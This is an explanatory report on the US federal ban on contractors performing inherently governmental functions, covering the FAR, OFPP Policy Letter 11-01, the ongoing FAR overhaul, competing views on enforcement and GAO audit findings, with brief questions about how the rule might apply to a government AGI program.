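# Weak enforcement of the ban on contractors performing inherently governmental functions, and whether it could bind an AGI program

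## What the rule reserves for government employees and who applies it

In United States federal procurement, an inherently governmental function is work so closely tied to the public interest that federal law or policy requires government employees to do it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, bans agencies from contracting out such work. Agencies can still buy many other services from companies, universities and nonprofit organizations. A contractor may run an agency's cafeteria, write its software or model its budget, but may not set its policy, award its contracts or command troops. The agency that wants to hire a contractor also decides, for each contract, whether the ban covers the work.

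For decades auditors have found agencies loosely applying the ban on contractors performing inherently governmental functions, and outsiders have had almost no way to enforce it. This would matter a good deal if the federal government ran or funded a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Such a program would probably rely on contractors for much of its technical work, and the ban would be one legal limit on how much decision-making it could give them. The ban's effectiveness would depend first on which functions it covers.

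### Three kinds of work

Most of the detail comes from Policy Letter 11-01, in which the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP, 2011) told agencies how to recognize reserved work and how to supervise contractors whose work is close to it. OFPP is the part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, that sets federal purchasing policy.

Picking the company that wins a federal contract is an inherently governmental function, so a federal employee must make the award even if outsiders helped compare the bids. Writing a first draft of the statement of work, which describes what the government wants done, is a closely associated function. A contractor may lawfully do it, but the task can become inherently governmental if nobody in the agency reads the draft critically. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own staff for closely associated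 functions, and if they hire a contractor, they must supervise it more closely than usual.

A function is critical if an agency needs enough of its own staff doing it to keep control of its mission, even if contractors do part of the work. One of OFPP's examples is mediation at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, whose mission is to settle labor disputes. The service could hire outside mediators for some cases, but without mediators of its own, it could not judge their work or continue if they left. OFPP declined to publish a list of critical functions, saying that they differ between agencies and change over time.

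Some commenters on the draft letter could not see how closely associated functions differed from critical ones. OFPP answered that agencies track closely associated work so that contractors do not displace decisions that belong to officials, and track critical work so that the agencies do not lose the ability to run themselves.

A single job often mixes reserved tasks with ordinary ones, so OFPP advised agencies to classify tasks rather than whole jobs. A chart in the letter divides some common ones roughly like this:

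| Area of work | Federal employees must | Contractors may, under close supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Set budget policy and program priorities | Model workloads, find facts, estimate what things should cost |
| Policy and regulation | Decide what a policy or regulation contains and how it applies | Draft documents, run analyses, lay out options |
| Hiring | Interview and select federal employees | Screen résumés under agency guidelines |
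| Choosing a contractor | Decide that prices are reasonable, vote on the selection board, award the contract | Write the technical evaluation, advise the board without a vote |
| Managing a contractor | Order changes, rule on costs, approve performance ratings, terminate the contract | Collect information on performance, recommend a rating, help assess claims |

### The definition and the two tests

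The definition comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, known as the FAIR Act. It calls a function inherently governmental if its tie to the public interest is so intimate that federal employees have to perform it. Taken alone that is close to circular, since it reserves whatever work needs reserving. The Act's elaboration is more useful. The term takes in functions that call for discretion in applying federal authority, or for value judgments in making decisions for the government. Congress gave five kinds of example:

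- binding the United States to act or not to act;
- advancing its interests by military or diplomatic action, in court, or through contract management;
- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
- appointing or directing federal officers and employees;
- exerting ultimate control over federal property and money.

The Act's definition also normally excludes routine internal services, such as mail, warehousing and building security, as well as gathering information for officials or giving them "advice, opinions, recommendations, or ideas". On the face of the statute, a consultant who recommends a policy does not perform an inherently governmental function, even if the official adopts every word. Most of the hard cases involve this kind of advice.

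OFPP's letter sets out two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental. A function meets the "nature of the function" test if it involves exercising the sovereign powers of the United States. Representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting someone and sentencing a convict to prison all qualify, even if the person doing them has little discretion. OFPP conceded that this test might be of limited value, and it doesn't cover most office work.

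The discretion test decides more cases. Under this test, a function is inherently governmental if exercising discretion commits the government to one course of action when at least two were open, unless existing policies, orders or other guidance already confine the choice. That guidance must both specify a range of acceptable decisions and subject the decisions to meaningful oversight, with final approval by an agency official whenever necessary. Contractors may still use discretion in choosing their own techniques, deciding whom to consult, picking research alternatives within the scope of the contract and setting how often to test.

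The Congressional Research Service's December 2014 survey for Congress, *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, includes a case decided on very similar reasoning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to have a contractor write, administer and grade licensing tests for reactor operators, and recommend who should get a license. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found nothing inherently governmental in the plan, because the commission's guidelines were too detailed to leave the contractor room for discretion or value judgments and the commission's own staff would decide who got a license.

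An official's signature does not always make an arrangement acceptable, however. Under Policy Letter 11-01, a contractor may not do work so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision. OFPP gave the example of an official who approves a price analysis while completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge. It called that approval a "rubber stamp" because the official can neither evaluate the draft independently nor consider alternatives. To prevent this, an agency needs enough in-house staff with the right expertise for the whole life of the contract. Agencies should also ask whether time pressure or the operating environment would make real control impossible, in which case government employees may have to do the work themselves.

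This is the most demanding part of the letter and the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on what an official understood when signing.

OFPP also rejected a "principal-agent" test that a few commenters had proposed. The test would have reserved a function for government employees whenever contracting it out created serious risks because the government could not be sure of controlling the contractors. OFPP agreed that risk underlies the whole definition but thought the test would identify few additional functions and would confuse people. As a result, a task does not become inherently governmental merely because a mistake in it would be grave.

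### FAR 7.503, step by step

The binding text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026), is much shorter than the policy letter. It opens with the ban: "Contracts shall not be used for the performance of inherently governmental functions." The section contains no exception for urgency, cost or a shortage of staff.

The ban comes with a list of 20 reserved functions, which is expressly incomplete. The list includes conducting criminal investigations, commanding military forces, conducting foreign relations, determining agency policy, setting program priorities for budget requests, directing federal employees, directing intelligence operations and approving federal licensing actions. The longest entry covers procurement. Only officials may decide what the government buys, approve contract documents, award or terminate contracts, or accept or reject what a contractor delivers.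 Most entries reserve only determining, approving or controlling, so contractors may do the supporting work. But a contractor may not even draft an agency's congressional testimony or its replies to auditors.

Section 7.503 then lists 19 functions that are generally not inherently governmental but may come close, depending on the nature of the work, the way the contractor performs it, or the way the government manages the contractor. These are called closely associated functions. They include preparing strategy options for policymakers, helping to develop regulations, evaluating another contractor's performance, giving legal advice to officials, and working in any situation where people might take the contractor for an agency employee. The section attaches no separate duty to this list, so agencies have to look elsewhere, mainly to Policy Letter 11-01, for what to do about these functions.

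The rule's one procedural step is a written determination that none of the functions are inherently governmental. The agency head or a "designated requirements official" must provide it to the contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, when the office that wants the work sends its statement of work or any later change to it. The determination should focus mainly on how far the arrangement would restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who use the contractor's work. The agency must resolve any internal disagreement under its own procedures before it issues a solicitation, the public invitation to bid.

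The agency itself decides whether its contract includes inherently governmental functions. The people who requested the contract usually make this determination, and they make it before anyone has seen how the contractor behaves. The section does not require the agency to publish the determination or send it to anyone beyond the contracting officer.

The only outside check in the section is that OMB officials may, but need not, review and modify an agency's decision about whether a function is inherently governmental. The FAR sets no trigger or deadline for such a review and no procedure for requesting one.

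Policy Letter 11-01 requires more documentation than the regulation does. For service purchases above the simplified acquisition threshold, a dollar limit below which agencies may use lighter procedures, the contract file should contain an analysis as well as a conclusion. The analysis must show that the work is not reserved by the list, the tests or any statute, and that the contractor's role would not preempt senior managers' choices. If the work is closely associated with inherently governmental functions, the agency must also show that it considered using its own employees and has the capacity to supervise the contractor. If the work is critical, the agency must show that it has enough internal capability to keep control.

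After awarding a contract, agencies are to keep reviewing what the contractor does, partly through yearly inventories of service contracts. An agency that finds a contractor doing reserved work must act promptly. It can tighten supervision, but if that fails, it must move the work to government employees and, where possible, end that part of the contract or let it lapse.

Under section 7.502, the subpart covers "all contracts for services" but excludes services the government obtains by appointing people to its own staff, through advisory committees of outside experts, or through personal services contracts that a statute authorizes. Under a personal services contract, the contractor's people work, in effect, as government employees under government supervision. The exclusions make some sense, since appointees answer to the government directly and committees only advise. But they also mean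 that Congress can let an agency bring in outsiders to work under its direction without triggering the ban.

Research organizations get no such exclusion. Under Policy Letter 11-01, federally funded research and development centers may do closely associated and critical work, but they may not perform inherently governmental functions. These centers are privately run institutions with long-term government sponsors, and they include most of the Energy Department's national laboratories.

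### What rests on statute and what does not

Congress enacted the definition of inherently governmental functions in the FAIR Act. The Act mainly requires agencies to publish a yearly list of the commercial activities their own employees perform, so that Congress and private firms can see which work might be opened to competition. The definition identifies the work that agencies leave off those lists. The general ban on contracting out that work is in the FAR.

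Congress has also declared particular functions inherently governmental in other statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. These functions include preparing agencies' strategic plans and operating the Army Corps of Engineers' hydroelectric plants. Sometimes Congress gets the same result by denying money for contracting a function out. A 2009 appropriations act requires civilian agencies to give special consideration to using federal employees for functions closely associated with inherently governmental ones, and the Defense Department must minimize its reliance on contractors for such work as far as practicable.

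The ban, the two lists and the written determination are set by regulation. The FAR Council, the body of purchasing agencies that writes the FAR, adopts its text through public notice and comment. The FAR generally binds agencies, though they may deviate from it for one contract or a class of contracts under certain conditions. In the version the Congressional Research Service quoted in 2014, the FAR's definition of "inherently governmental function" includes the disclaimer "This definition is a policy determination, not a legal determination."

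The nature and discretion tests, the category of critical functions and the supervision checklist are guidance. OFPP ended Policy Letter 11-01 by stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government, and the Congressional Research Service judged that the letter "arguably lacks the force and effect of law". An agency that ignores the two tests departs from White House policy, but it breaks a binding rule only if the contract also violates the ban in the FAR. The most searching part of the system, which asks whether officials can really judge the contractor's work, therefore has the weakest legal basis.

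### How the definition developed

In September 1992, OFPP issued Policy Letter 92-1, which defined inherently governmental functions "as a matter of policy" and attached lists of examples much like today's. Six years later Congress put nearly the same definition in the FAIR Act, changing "mandate" to "require". The bill began in 1997 as the Freedom from Government Competition Act, and its sponsors wanted agencies to comply with OMB Circular A-76, the older policy of relying on private firms for commercial services. In 2003 OMB revised the circular, replacing the 1992 letter and counting a function as inherently governmental only if it involved "substantial" discretion. Agencies then had similar definitions in the statute, the circular and the FAR, each elaborated differently.

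In 2008 Congress told the Office of Management and Budget to produce a single consistent definition of inherently governmental functions and to develop criteria for identifying critical functions. President Obama repeated the request in a March 2009 memorandum, in which he warned that the line between reserved and commercial work had blurred. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) published a draft policy letter in March 2010 and received comments from more than 30,350 people. About 30,000 of them sent the same form letter, asking OFPP to treat closely associated and critical functions as inherently governmental too. About 240 sent an opposing form letter, warning that the policy would scare managers away from using contractors. OFPP refused to widen the definition, arguing that agencies would lose access to expertise they needed. The final letter, issued in September 2011, kept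 the 1998 wording of the definition but added to the list of reserved functions combat, some security work close to combat, decisions that a price is fair and reasonable, and the choice of grant recipients. OFPP also promised to update the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) to match. As of March 2026 the FAR list still has none of those additions, so someone who reads only the regulation will see that the command of military forces is reserved but not that combat is.

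### The position in December 2026

The FAR Council is rewriting the FAR under Executive Order 14275 of April 2025, which directed it to keep only what statutes require or sound procurement needs. The council began by issuing model deviations, which agencies could adopt in place of each part of the FAR until formal rules were ready. The interim version of Part 7, published as *FAR Overhaul*, states the ban more plainly: "Contracts must not be used to perform inherently governmental functions." It keeps both lists, as well as the exclusions, the written determination and OMB's power of review. It also makes agency heads or their designees responsible for ensuring that no purchase request or contract assigns such work to a contractor.

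The formal replacement for Part 7 followed in June 2026. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposed rule covering seven parts of the FAR, would move the ban from subpart 7.5 to a new subpart 37.3, among the rules on service contracts. The council reasons that nobody can plan a service contract without knowing which work a contractor may legally do. The rule would also delete the provisions on competitions between federal employees and private firms under Circular A-76, because Congress has blocked new competitions since 2008. That deletion would not change the ban, and the rule would keep both lists, without the 2011 additions.

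The FAR Council describes its changes to Part 37 as involving no substantive change in policy. For this subpart that is mostly right, but some differences in the wording could matter:

- The proposed text still demands a written determination but no longer names the agency head or a designated requirements official as the person who must supply it. Agencies would have to fill that gap in their own procedures, and a careless one might leave nobody clearly answerable.
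- The exclusions in 7.502 disappear. Appointments and advisory committees are not service contracts, so little changes for them. Personal services contracts are service contracts under the proposed definition, and on its face the ban would now reach even those that a statute authorizes.
- Duties after the award would appear beside the ban. Agencies would have to assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors encroaching on reserved work, require contractors to identify themselves where their status might be unclear, and see that contractor-produced documents are marked or disclose the contractor's involvement.

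The checklist in Policy Letter 11-01 and existing provisions of Part 37 already cover much the same duties after award. Putting these duties next to the ban in a binding regulation would still make the written rule modestly stronger.

Comments on the June proposals closed on July 23, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). OMB (2026) had announced that two more packages would follow. The first came out on September 18, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), and covered 16 parts of the FAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Work was still under way on October 1, when Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) confirmed that the government had asked the procurement official Kevin Rhodes to stay on in a limited role to help put the overhaul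 in place. There is no sign of a final rule for Part 37 as of early December 2026, so the ban remains in section 7.503 of both the codified and the interim text.

Policy Letter 11-01 is probably still in force, though its status is less certain. OFPP set no expiry date for it, and no notice withdrawing it has turned up. But the overhaul has moved a good deal of material from the FAR into new non-binding guides, and OFPP could likewise replace the letter with a non-binding guide, without the notice and comment that a change to the ban itself would ordinarily need.

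## Three views of how much the rule binds

Agencies decide for themselves which of their contracts include work reserved for government employees, and experts disagree about whether that is sensible or a defect. The Congressional Research Service's *Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations* (2010) traces the disagreement to *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court distinguished executive officials' legal duties from the political powers they use at their own discretion. Commentators still differ over how much discretion the executive branch should have in classifying a function, and over who should hold it to account.

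Officials and contractors tend to see the ban as a management discipline that works reasonably well. Watchdogs, unions and several legal scholars think agencies apply it weakly or not at all. Some of these critics also argue that the definition makes the ban too easy to satisfy, so stricter enforcement would change little.

### A management discipline

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy made the fullest case for leaving the decision with agencies in Policy Letter 11-01. The letter's stated aim was for government to act on "informed, independent judgments made by government officials". Whether officials keep that independence depends on the circumstances of each contract. Guarding an office building is ordinary commercial work, but providing security in a volatile, high-risk place may be inherently governmental if the responsible official cannot foresee what the guards will face, and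 so cannot specify in advance what they may do. Similarly, a judge deciding a dispute exercises the authority of the United States, but a private arbitrator does not, even when a federal agency is a party. A list of functions alone cannot settle such cases, so OFPP left them to the officials who know the work.

OFPP also saw much of the system as management practice. When commenters proposed dropping the category of closely associated functions, OFPP kept it but agreed that it was more an internal control than a separate class of work. OFPP expected agencies to fix many cases of overreliance by assigning more people to manage the contracts, without taking the work back from the contractor. On this view, the rule can succeed without visible enforcement because officials can prevent violations by planning contracts well.

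The officials who draw the line also answer to others. OFPP told every agency with at least 100 full-time employees to name a senior official accountable for the policy and to send the name to the White House budget office each year. Auditors add outside pressure. In November 2010, OFPP told agencies to examine their use of contractors for advisory and professional services after it reviewed reports by GAO, congressional committees and inspectors general, who are the agencies' internal watchdogs. Congress can go further by restricting money or declaring a function inherently governmental. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so when the Reagan administration tried to privatize work such as depot maintenance, the overhaul of military equipment.

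Contractors accept more of this than one might expect. In *Balancing Act*, Chvotkin (2010) testified to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Professional Services Council, an association of nearly 350 firms that sell services to the government. He agreed that only federal employees should perform inherently governmental functions, and said cost should not be a primary concern for work that really must stay in government hands. He called OFPP's draft policy letter balanced and "founded in sound management strategy rather than ideology". The association also supported the Defense Secretary's 2009 plan to add more than 35,000 professionals, although the plan would move 17,000 to 20,000 contracted jobs into the government.

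He objected to how the Defense Department carried out the plan. The military services had quotas for insourcing, which means moving work from contractors to government employees. By the department's own account, only a third of the positions it had picked were inherently governmental or critical. In one case the Air Force planned to take over flight simulator and instructor work to save a little over $400,000 on a five-year contract worth more than $220 million, and that estimate left out some of the government's own costs. Chvotkin's members stood to lose this work, but the example supports OFPP's preference for judgment over numerical targets, because an official with a quota has little reason to ask which jobs most need a government employee.

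The main argument against lawsuits is that they would cause delay. Soloway (2002), then the council's president, opposed a bill that he said would eventually force every service contract through a cost competition between federal employees and private firms. He warned that purchases that took weeks or months would take years. His warning was about cost competitions, but a right to sue over classification could cause similar delays, because a great many advisory contracts come close to the line and a court would have to study how each agency supervised its contractor. Soloway also pointed to existing checks on contractors, including competition, audits, performance ratings and invoice validation. These mostly concern price and quality, however, so they may not catch a contractor who does excellent work and bills for it accurately when an official should have done that work.

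The current rewrite of the purchasing rules leans toward this first view. According to the law firm Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress* (2026), the FAR Council describes the change as a move from a compliance-driven system toward one based on principles, with more discretion for contracting officers. In *PSC Welcomes First Four Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), the Professional Services Council, a trade association, praised a framework that "empowers the acquisition workforce".

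OFPP's system relies on officials who can judge what contractors give them. Chvotkin himself told the Senate that the government lacked the "requisite capabilities" to direct and manage its operations effectively, whether contractors or its own employees did the work. He meant this as an argument for hiring, but it is also some of the stronger testimony against the idea that the discipline was working in 2010.

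### A largely unenforced rule

Critics of the rule's enforcement argue that agencies have little incentive to apply it strictly. The office that wants a contractor usually writes the determination that the contract is lawful, and section 7.503 of the FAR sets no penalty for getting it wrong. The office gets the help it asked for if it certifies too readily, but it may have nobody to do the work if it refuses.

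The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, looked for signs of this in job advertisements. The group's *To Be or Not To Be (Contracted Out)* describes a contractor post supporting United States Cyber Command, in which a legislative affairs specialist would prepare talking points and get leaders ready to testify before Congress "with minimal guidance" or "with no guidance". The FAR forbids contractors from drafting testimony, which is not quite the same as preparing a witness, and the group called such tasks "borderline illegal". But an agency that advertises for someone to do work this close to a prohibited function with little or no guidance is plainly not planning the closer supervision that OFPP asked for.

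The group's larger point is that nobody could tell how widespread the problem was, because most agencies had no records comparable to the Army's. The Army once identified 2,357 contractors performing inherently governmental functions, which the group credits to its unusually good tracking of service contracts. In another of the group's examples, an employee of a small federal commission reported the problem in 2015 to the Office of Special Counsel, which receives whistleblower complaints. The employee said the commission's executive director was a part-time contractor who was committing government funds and approving transactions with his own firm.

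Dan Guttman, a lawyer who has studied government contracting since the 1970s, instead blames the weak enforcement on personnel ceilings, the limits that both parties have placed on the number of federal employees. In *Who's Doing Work for Government*, Guttman (2002) told a Senate committee that the principle was "increasingly a fiction or figleaf". When Congress creates a program without allowing the agency to hire for it, the agency contracts the work out, even if the work is inherently governmental. In 1989 and 1990 Senator David Pryor's subcommittee, which Guttman served as counsel, found that the Energy Department knew it was paying support contractors about $25,000 more per person per year than officials cost. It did so because the ceilings left it no choice. If Guttman is right, a penalty for wrong determinations would not fix much by itself, since an honest determination could leave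 the agency unable to run its program.

Soloway answered at the same hearing that Guttman's work concerned only the "occasional involvement" of contractors in policymaking, and that the government had since refined the rules on reserved work. His reply does not really address the ceilings, which put the same pressure on agencies however carefully OFPP words the rule. In *Government by Contract*, written after the 2011 letter, Guttman (2017) still called the policy "a mantra detached from reality." He also recalled that in 2002 the Army's estimates of its contractor support workforce ranged from 100,000 to 600,000 people. An agency this unsure how many contractors it has is unlikely to know which of them are making decisions.

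Paul Verkuil, a law professor, made a similar case in his book *Outsourcing Sovereignty*. According to Pierce's (2008) review, Verkuil found that agencies had contracted out functions they should have kept and had too few employees to negotiate and monitor the contracts. Verkuil's *Outsourcing Government Services* (2009) cited a congressional report showing that the value of federal contracts rose from $203 billion to $377 billion between fiscal years 2000 and 2005. He called outsourcing inevitable and wanted the government to become much better at contracting.

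Federal employee unions share the diagnosis and want more of the work brought back into government. The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) said that contractors were performing functions that were clearly inherently governmental or closely associated with them. It welcomed a Department of Homeland Security goal of converting 3,300 contractor positions to federal ones, but noted that the department had more than 200,000 contractors, so the goal covered less than 2 percent of them. In *Contractors How Much Are They Costing the Government* (2012), the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) supported making agencies list their service contracts to identify work they should correct, give up or bring in-house. Unions gain members when agencies insource, and Chvotkin's firms gain revenue when they do not, so neither side's testimony is a substitute for audits.

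Jon Michaels, another law professor, thinks some agencies have reasons to prefer contractors for sensitive work. His *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010) describes "workarounds", contracts that let executive officials reach policy goals that would otherwise be difficult or unlawful. In one hypothetical, career staff at the Department of Health and Human Services resist the president's agenda on family planning. The secretary gives the research and the drafting of new rules to a private think tank that is friendlier to the agenda or simply wants more contracts, and the think tank's work then supplies the official record for the rules. The problem in this example is a contractor that is too responsive to the official who hired it, rather than one that is out of control. Michaels argues that the existing regulations, including the FAIR Act, focus on efficiency and have not readily exposed this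 practice.

Ted Hirt, reviewing Michaels's later book *Constitutional Coup* for the Federalist Society, replied that the field was "already subject to some regulation" and cited Policy Letter 11-01. That is true, but most of the letter's safeguards depend on officials wanting to keep contractors within bounds. They protect well against a contractor who takes over decisions while officials are not paying attention, but much less when a senior official wants the contractor to replace the civil service's judgment.

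### A definition that approval can satisfy

In 2006 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, hired six consultants from CACI. They helped process cases on whether to suspend or debar other contractors, which would bar those firms from new federal contracts. Two years earlier, the agency had considered suspending or debarring CACI itself. The agency's inspector general investigated and found that the consultants had not performed an inherently governmental function, because "government staff retained authority" over the decisions and CACI only gave assistance and analysis. The inspector general added that using contractors for this work might not be prudent. The Project On Government Oversight, which had reported on the contract, called this "double-speak" for work that government employees should perform.

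The case counts against the view that enforcement is the main problem. An outside reviewer applied the definition to the contract and cleared it. More audits of the same kind would presumably clear more such contracts.

Guttman asked in his 2002 testimony whether it matters if officials or contractors drafted a document that a cabinet secretary signs without reading. Senator Pryor had asked GAO a similar question in 1989. The Energy Department was using contractors as hearing examiners in security clearance cases, and a contractor was preparing congressional testimony, including the secretary's. The department argued that the secretary could review the examiners' decisions. GAO was not persuaded, and held that the test was how much discretion and value judgment a contractor actually exercised.

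A signature alone does not satisfy the rule, at least as GAO and OFPP have read it. Guttman agreed that the test had to be one of substance if the principle was to have any effect, but he doubted that it would do more than keep up appearances in a government that had deliberately spread its powers among private organizations. The test is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to establish whether an official could have reached a different conclusion, and the official often depends on the contractor for the knowledge needed to do that.

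Guttman gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, lost in 2003. Linda Ham, a NASA shuttle official, had relied on a Boeing analysis indicating that a foam strike posed no threat to the mission. She later explained that NASA had to rely on its contractors for such analysis: "We don’t have the tools to do that." Formally, the division of labor was proper, because a contractor gave technical advice and a government official made the decision. But NASA could not have checked the advice, so Boeing's judgment in effect determined the decision.

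In 1962, a cabinet-level panel under budget director David Bell warned President Kennedy that the government needed enough technical competence of its own to keep outside advice from becoming technical decision-making in practice. The panel expected higher pay and more interesting work to draw experts from the civil service to contractors, leaving the government steadily less able to supervise those contractors. It nonetheless put off the larger questions and accepted the existing partnership as good for the country.

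A milder complaint is that the government has had too many versions of the definition. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that the multiple versions had raised questions about whether contractors were doing reserved work because of them, and the Project On Government Oversight has urged the government to settle on one. A single definition would help, but it would not have given NASA the expertise to check Boeing's analysis.

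Guttman's own remedy is to focus less on which work contractors may do and more on the rules that apply to them. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute for federal employees, the Freedom of Information Act and federal pay caps generally do not apply to contractors. He proposed reviewing these differences and developing an ethics of public service for everyone whom taxpayers pay to do the government's work. He compared it to the duty of doctors, who know far more than their patients, to disclose risks and obtain consent. He admitted that applying identical rules to everyone might destroy the qualities for which the government hires contractors.

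This third view may be too pessimistic, because enforcing OFPP's staffing requirement would change a good deal. An agency that took the requirement seriously would have to hire its own experts or stop using the contractor for that work. The disagreement between those who blame enforcement and those who blame the definition is therefore partly about whether the government can recruit and keep these experts.

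### The questions that divide them

Four factual questions separate these positions:

- Do agencies detect reserved work when contractors are doing it? If the rule works as a management discipline, agencies' own reviews should find problems before outsiders do. If it is largely unenforced, violations should turn up mainly where an auditor or whistleblower looks closely. A clean review is harder to interpret, because the inspector general in the CACI case found no violation even though the arrangement looked unwise.
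- Do agencies correct what they find? OFPP expected prompt action, but Guttman's account of personnel ceilings suggests that agencies will often leave the contractor in place because they cannot hire a replacement.
- Can outsiders compel an agency to comply? Supporters of the first view would rather they could not, so here the argument is partly about values. The factual part is whether a competing company, a union or a member of the public has any route to a court or to GAO, and whether anyone has used it successfully.
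- Would the rule reach an AGI program, and hold once the program was under pressure? Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote in 1997 that developing nuclear weapons during the Cold War had been an inherently governmental function. The government could not recruit enough talent as civil servants, he explained, so it hired contractors to do the work in government-owned facilities. An AGI program might well face the same shortage, and its officials would then have to approve technical work that few people outside the contractors could evaluate.

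## What auditors found in individual contracts

Since 1991 GAO has repeatedly read agencies' contract files and questioned the officials responsible, partly to find out whether contractors were doing work reserved for government employees. It has seldom been able to confirm that they were. More often it found contractors doing tasks closely associated with such work, such as helping to develop policy or evaluate other contractors, under officials who supervised them much as they would any other supplier. Many files also lacked records showing who really made the decisions.

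These findings differ in seriousness. Hiring contractors to perform inherently governmental functions breaks the ban, while poorly supervising their work on closely associated functions doesn't break it but makes a breach more likely. When a form is missing, there may be a serious problem or none at all.

### Contracts that may have included reserved work

When Senator Pryor asked about the government's growing use of consultants, GAO (1991) searched the Constitution, the Federalist Papers, statutes, court decisions, White House circulars and agencies' own guidance, and found no clear definition of an inherently governmental function. It then chose 108 consulting contracts at random from the Energy Department, the Transportation Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Eighty did not appear to involve inherently governmental functions. GAO questioned parts of the other 28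 but did not conclude that any broke the rule, because both the definition and the contracts were too vague. For example, a contract might require a company "to assist" an agency without showing how much of the work the company did.

In one of the questioned cases, an Energy Department office in Albuquerque had used the same utility consultant since 1983. The consultant testified for the department and the Air Force at least twice in a New Mexico rate case, and proposed the work orders that would keep him on the case. His job also included preparing questions for cross-examining other witnesses. The department's rules barred contractors from drafting or presenting such testimony as representatives of the government.

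A department official told GAO that a government representative had to be at every meeting the consultant attended, but conceded that contractors were "on the edge" of making policy. The consultant said that government representatives had not always been there, though the agencies had since fixed this. The only department employee who knew the subject had several years less experience than the consultant and was close to retirement.

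EPA hired a contractor to develop the criteria the agency would use to define "inherently governmental activities", as one task under a contract worth about $9 million. GAO thought the contractor was taking the lead on important policy. It also saw a possible conflict of interest, since the firm might later work on activities it had classified as suitable for contracting. EPA officials agreed that the agency probably should have done the work itself, but said it had too few people and too little expertise.

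The clearest example in GAO's audits comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA is also the nearest precedent for a government AGI program, because its work is highly technical and much of it is secret. GAO's *Support Service Contracts* (2019) covers the agency's contracts for professional help, such as program management and engineering advice. These are separate from the much larger contracts under which companies and universities run the weapons laboratories. GAO read the work statements for 12 of 407 support contracts and interviewed the officials overseeing all 12 and 11 of the contractors.

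One work statement called for the contractor to award contracts to foreign organizations on NNSA's behalf and to review what those organizations delivered. The officials in charge said they did not usually see such a task in a work statement, and that the contract dated from 2012, before they took it over. They were not worried, because the program office was heavily involved. But the FAR reserves the awarding of contracts for government officials, so the office's involvement would have been enough only if the contractor had just been helping officials choose. GAO did not report whether the contractor had actually awarded anything, so its finding covers only what NNSA asked the contractor to do.

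Another NNSA contractor was to visit a foreign country every year and meet its military and government officials to develop opportunities for the agency to gain greater access. The FAR reserves the conduct of foreign relations for government employees. NNSA said its staff reviewed the contractor's material in advance and attended some of the meetings, but it is unclear what happened at the others.

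According to GAO, the Defense Department's inspector general recommended in February 1991 that the department specify which functions its own employees must perform, and the department agreed. But a written definition of those functions can make a doubtful contract easier to defend, as happened when the General Services Administration's inspector general cleared CACI's consultants.

### Sensitive work under ordinary supervision

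Auditors found much stronger evidence that agencies supervised contractors weakly than that contractors did work reserved for government employees. GAO's *Managing Service Contracts* (2011) reviewed 230 work statements for professional and management support at five civilian agencies: Homeland Security, Transportation, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Agency for International Development (USAID) and the National Science Foundation. At least 120 of them included services that the FAR lists as close to reserved work. The Transportation Department, for example, wanted a contractor to prepare the government's independent cost estimates and make recommendations about new purchases.

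HUD wanted a contractor's help with a new agency-wide strategic plan. The contractor was to interview people inside and outside HUD, conduct surveys and help identify priorities. GAO classified this work as support, but if the contractor had ended up preparing the plan, it would have been doing work that Congress reserves for government employees.

GAO then studied 12 contracts and orders in more depth, at least nine of which involved closely associated work. Officials on almost all of them had checked for reserved work before the award, as the FAR requires. None said that they had also checked for closely associated work, so they could have missed the need to plan for closer supervision. The FAR's rule on extra supervision was in a different part from the ban, and officials did not seem to connect the two. The FAR Council's 2026 proposal to put them side by side would address this particular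 problem.

During the contracts, officials mostly reviewed the contractor's products, invoices and status reports. Some did become concerned about the contractor's role, usually because they were new to the program or had taken over the contract from someone else:

- At the Transportation Department's airline information office, contractors had built certain information systems and had been the only people running them for several years. A senior official worried that no government employee knew enough to oversee them. The office planned to hire some, but budget limits and other priorities held this up.
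- USAID's new mission in Sudan had come to depend on its contractor's expertise, partly because of security and logistical problems. Officials wrote an order setting out the government's responsibilities nearly three years after the award.
- Two interagency research offices supported by the National Science Foundation had only one or two federal employees each. Officials wrote manuals to keep the offices running, and said the manuals also helped prevent anyone from giving reserved work to contractors by accident.
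- Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of Homeland Security, cut the staff on one contract from 90 to about 22, mainly by moving budget and purchasing support to government employees.

These cases partly support the view that the rule works as a management discipline, since the officials found the problems themselves. But they found them after the award, often because someone new happened to look at the contract. A contract that stays with the same team for years may never get such a review.

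Homeland Security was the only one of the five agencies with a process for identifying these risks in advance, which makes its later record rather discouraging. After an earlier GAO recommendation, it had begun reviewing professional support contracts over $1 million for closely associated work. GAO's *DHS Service Contracts* (2020) examines eight department contracts, all of which needed extra attention from managers. For six of them, officials could not name any oversight tasks they had added in response. They checked the quality of what the contractor delivered, which would not reveal whether the contractor had begun making decisions.

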